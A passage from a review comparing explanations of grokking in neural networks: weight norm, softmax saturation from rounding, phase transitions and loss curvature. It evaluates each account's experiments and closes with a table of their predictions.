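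The formula could be accurate even if its explanation of the delay were wrong. Those runs differed in learning rate (η) and weight decay (λ), so any other cause of the delay that acted at a speed proportional to ηλ would give similar predictions. Truong and colleagues also shrank the weights by 10% at the memorisation step, which should have shortened the delay by about 420 steps according to the formula. The median change was instead an increase of 80 steps, with a 95% interval from −353 to +419. This result comes from only three runs, but it fits their view that the weights must also change direction.

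Other researchers object that a network can generalise while its norm rises. Chou and colleagues point out that Kumar and colleagues saw this in modular addition without weight decay. *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* (2025) concludes that the norm correlates with grokking in many studies, but that its causal role remains unclear.

Large initial weights also make training lazier, so the norm account and the lazy-to-rich account often predict the same result. Multiplying the logits by a constant could distinguish them, because it changes the output scale without changing the initial size of the weights.

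One of Liu and colleagues' main examples may be a different phenomenon. Their network learned handwritten digits from only 1,000 images, starting with greatly enlarged weights. When Chou and colleagues repeated this with initial weights six times the normal size, the representation got worse before the onset, as measured by both its critical dimension and the accuracy of a newly fitted readout. With normal initial weights and 10,000 images, the representation did not get worse and there was no delay. In Liu and colleagues' example, much of the delay came from a training set-up that first harmed the representation.

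### Overconfident outputs and rounding errors

Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues (2025), in *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability*, instead explain grokking by the growth of the logits. Once a network gets every training example right, it can lower its loss by scaling up all its logits by the same factor. If there are two possible answers and the right one's logit is 5 higher, doubling the logits cuts the loss from 0.0067 to 0.000045 without changing the network's answer. Prieto and colleagues found that after memorisation, gradient descent moves the weights largely in the direction that scales up the logits. They call this scaling naïve loss minimisation.

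If the logits keep growing, learning can stop. The loss on an example is ln(1 + e⁻ᵐ), where m is the right answer's lead over all the others combined. In the usual 32-bit arithmetic, 1 + e⁻ᵐ rounds to exactly 1 once m exceeds about 16.6, so the loss and the gradient for the right answer become zero. Prieto and colleagues call this softmax collapse, after the function that turns logits into probabilities.

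Without weight decay, networks with two hidden layers stayed at chance test accuracy on arithmetic modulo 113 when trained on 40% of the pairs. With more training data, test accuracy began to rise, then stopped improving when rounding errors set in, which happened later with 64-bit numbers. Deliberately setting the right answer's gradient to zero stopped progress in much the same way.

Prieto and colleagues then replaced softmax with StableMax, which grows linearly instead of exponentially. With logits of 20 and 0, softmax gives the wrong answer a probability of about two in a billion, while StableMax gives it 4.5%, which is too large to be lost to rounding. With this change, the networks grokked without weight decay while their weight norm rose substantially, so grokking doesn't require a falling norm. But StableMax also changes the loss at ordinary precision, so this experiment doesn't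 isolate the effect of rounding.

Barron, Gnanapragasam and Tschannen (2026), in *A Fix for Softmax and Cross-Entropy*, do isolate it. The gradient for the right answer's logit has two mathematically equal forms:

1/(1 + e⁻ᵐ) − 1 = −e⁻ᵐ/(1 + e⁻ᵐ)

Standard software uses the left-hand form, which rounds to zero when m is large. The right-hand form stays accurate until m is about 88. On addition modulo 31 with weight decay, networks with the corrected loss grokked sooner in all five seeds and ended with a test accuracy of 100%, compared with an average of 94% for the standard loss. When Barron and colleagues trained networks on a² + b² modulo 97 without weight decay, test accuracy reached about 61% with both losses. With the standard loss, training then crossed the rounding limit and accuracy fell to 23%, while with the corrected loss it rose to 85%.

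The sudden fall comes from AdamW, which divides each update by a running estimate of the gradient's size. While the gradients are rounded to zero, this estimate shrinks. When an example drops back below the limit, its gradient returns and AdamW divides it by the now tiny estimate, producing a very large step.

Rounding errors can therefore stop or reverse generalisation, but they don't explain the plateau in the standard experiment. Nanda and colleagues and Varma and colleagues both found long plateaus even though they used 64-bit numbers for the loss, which raises the limit on m to about 36.7. Barron and colleagues calculate that weight decay in those experiments holds m near 18, well below that limit.

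Naïve loss minimisation could still contribute to those plateaus. Prieto and colleagues tested it with ⊥Grad, a training method that removes the part of the gradient scaling up the logits. Networks trained this way generalised without a separate memorisation phase. Yildirim's sphere-confined transformers also generalised without the delay, but limiting the output weights alone wasn't enough to remove it, so logit growth is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

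If scaling causes the stall, Fourier structure should also form early when training updates no longer go into scaling. Measuring the structure during training with ⊥Grad would test this. The explanation doesn't predict whether structure, causal control or accuracy comes first in an ordinary run.

### A phase transition

Rubin, Seroussi and Ringel (2023), in *Grokking as a First Order Phase Transition in Two Layer Networks*, treat grokking as a change of state, like water freezing. In their theory, as summarised in *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025), a quantity similar to energy has two minima, one for memorising and one for generalising. As regularisation or training time increases, the generalising minimum becomes the more stable of the two, and the network switches to it in a discontinuous jump.

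This explanation best fits the co-emergence claim. If the whole network moves from one state to another, a single change should alter its geometry, its answers and what its components control. Mehendale and Chopra's transformers match this prediction most closely, with test accuracy, excluded loss and most of the output counts changing at nearly the same time.

The objection to the phase-transition account is that some changes start far too early, most clearly the rise in excluded loss. A defender could reply that two phases can coexist, as ice and water do, and according to the summary, Rubin and colleagues' theory includes mixed phases. The general solution could then grow for a long time inside a network that mostly memorises. But the account would then predict the same order of events as the competing-circuits account.

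Both accounts also predict a sharp change at a critical amount of data, with mixtures of memorising and generalising near that amount, so ungrokking doesn't distinguish them. Testing for hysteresis might distinguish them. A system shows hysteresis if its final state depends on its starting state, as when very pure water stays liquid below freezing point. Researchers could train two networks on the same number of pairs, one starting from random weights and the other already grokked. With hysteresis, the first would keep memorising and the second would keep generalising.

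Varma and colleagues suggest ungrokking as a quicker way to find out where a network trained from scratch would end up. This assumes that there is no hysteresis, so both routes lead to the same result. Testing the assumption would take very long runs, because networks trained near the critical dataset size generalise so slowly that a delay could be mistaken for hysteresis. Some of Varma and colleagues' runs spent millions of epochs at partial accuracy before generalising completely.

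### Curvature of the loss

Yongzhong Xu, in *Low-Dimensional and Transversely Curved Optimization Dynamics in Grokking*, proposes that training is confined to a narrow region of weight space during the plateau, until the curvature of the loss around it grows and the network escapes. Xu measures the curvature by taking one training step on batch A and then one on batch B, repeating this in the opposite order, and comparing the resulting weights:

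D = ‖θ_AB − θ_BA‖ / (‖ηg_A‖ ‖ηg_B‖)

Here g_A and g_B are the gradients on the two batches. If the loss had no curvature, the order wouldn't matter and D would be zero.

D rises before networks generalise, but it also rises on operations where they never do. It eventually grew at least 500-fold on the four operations modulo 97 that networks grokked and at most 47-fold on the two that they didn't. The early rise looked alike in both groups, so Xu could tell them apart only afterwards.

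Xu also reports a more detailed order of events from one run on addition. The two largest singular values of a matrix that helps set the attention weights became almost equal at step 1,700. Curvature rose at step 2,000, one singular value became dominant at step 2,800, and accuracy reached 90% at step 3,100. The explanation predicts a geometric change before generalisation, but in the shape of the weights rather than in Fourier structure. It does not predict when a component starts to control the output.

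In the key experiment, Xu identified 16 main directions in which the attention weights had moved during an ordinary run, then, from step 500, reduced the part of the gradient outside them. A 75% reduction delayed grokking by 600 to 800 steps, and removing that part entirely stopped all 12 runs from grokking. As a control, Xu repeated this with 16 random directions. Partial reductions then changed the onset of grokking by fewer than 50 steps, but complete removal again prevented it.

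The complete removal is not evidence for Xu's explanation in particular. A network whose 290,000 weights can move in only 16 directions is unlikely to learn much, whichever directions they are. The lazy-to-rich account predicts the same failure, since such a network can hardly learn new features.

The control for the partial reductions is weak, although these reductions look more specific. Sixteen random directions contain almost none of the gradient, so reducing everything outside them shrinks nearly the whole gradient by the same factor. AdamW largely cancels such a change when it divides by the gradient's size. The main directions probably contain much more of the gradient, so the same procedure changes the gradient's direction as well as its size. A better control would use other directions that contain as much of the gradient as the main ones.

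Xu then tried to increase the curvature signal by repeatedly pushing the weights along the difference between θ_AB and θ_BA, with pushes 50 to 500 times as large as an ordinary gradient step. All 27 runs still generalised at about the usual time, around step 3,200, as they did after random pushes of the same size. Rising curvature therefore doesn't cause generalisation in modular arithmetic.

The result differs on other tasks. In *Early-Warning Signals of Grokking*, Xu trained transformers to track how deeply brackets are nested and to translate simple commands into sequences of actions. On the bracket task, one large push moved the onset of grokking from about step 2,900 to step 1,500. On the command task, grokking began at about step 8,500 with repeated small disturbances, compared with steps 9,500 to 17,500 in ordinary runs. Xu reports this as a 32% improvement, but it is about 11% relative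 to the fastest ordinary run. A single large push on the command task prevented grokking within the training budget. Suppression delayed or prevented grokking on both tasks.

### The predictions side by side

| Explanation | Predicted order | Discriminating test | Present result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competing circuits | Structure and control during the plateau, then accuracy as memorisation fades | Continue training a grokked network on too little data | Generalisation is lost, as predicted; the account doesn't yet explain grokking without weight decay |
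| Slow encoder, fast readout | Structure builds up through the plateau, then accuracy (**same order as competing circuits**) | Fit a new readout to an encoder frozen during the plateau | The encoder improves early, but the evidence doesn't separate a biased readout from a biased encoder |
| Lazy to rich, strict reading | All three near the onset (**same as phase transition**) | Check whether features change before the onset | They do, which contradicts this reading |
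| Lazy to rich, looser reading | Slow feature learning, then accuracy (**same as slow encoder**) | Reduce the output scale without changing the initial weight norm | Less lazy training removes the delay; large initial weights fit the weight-norm account too |
| Weight norm | Structure and accuracy both wait for the norm to fall | Look for generalisation while the norm rises | This occurs, so a falling norm isn't necessary, though the norm strongly affects speed |
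| Softmax saturation | Structure and accuracy both early once the stall is removed; no fixed order otherwise | Correct the rounding without changing the loss | Grokking is faster and more stable, but plateaus also occur without rounding errors |
| Phase transition | All three together; with mixed phases, **same as competing circuits** | Compare new and grokked networks on the same small training set | Several measures change together, but excluded loss rises much earlier; hysteresis in transformers remains open |
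| Loss curvature | Curvature, then accuracy; no prediction for control | Increase the curvature signal directly | No effect in modular arithmetic, faster grokking on the bracket task |
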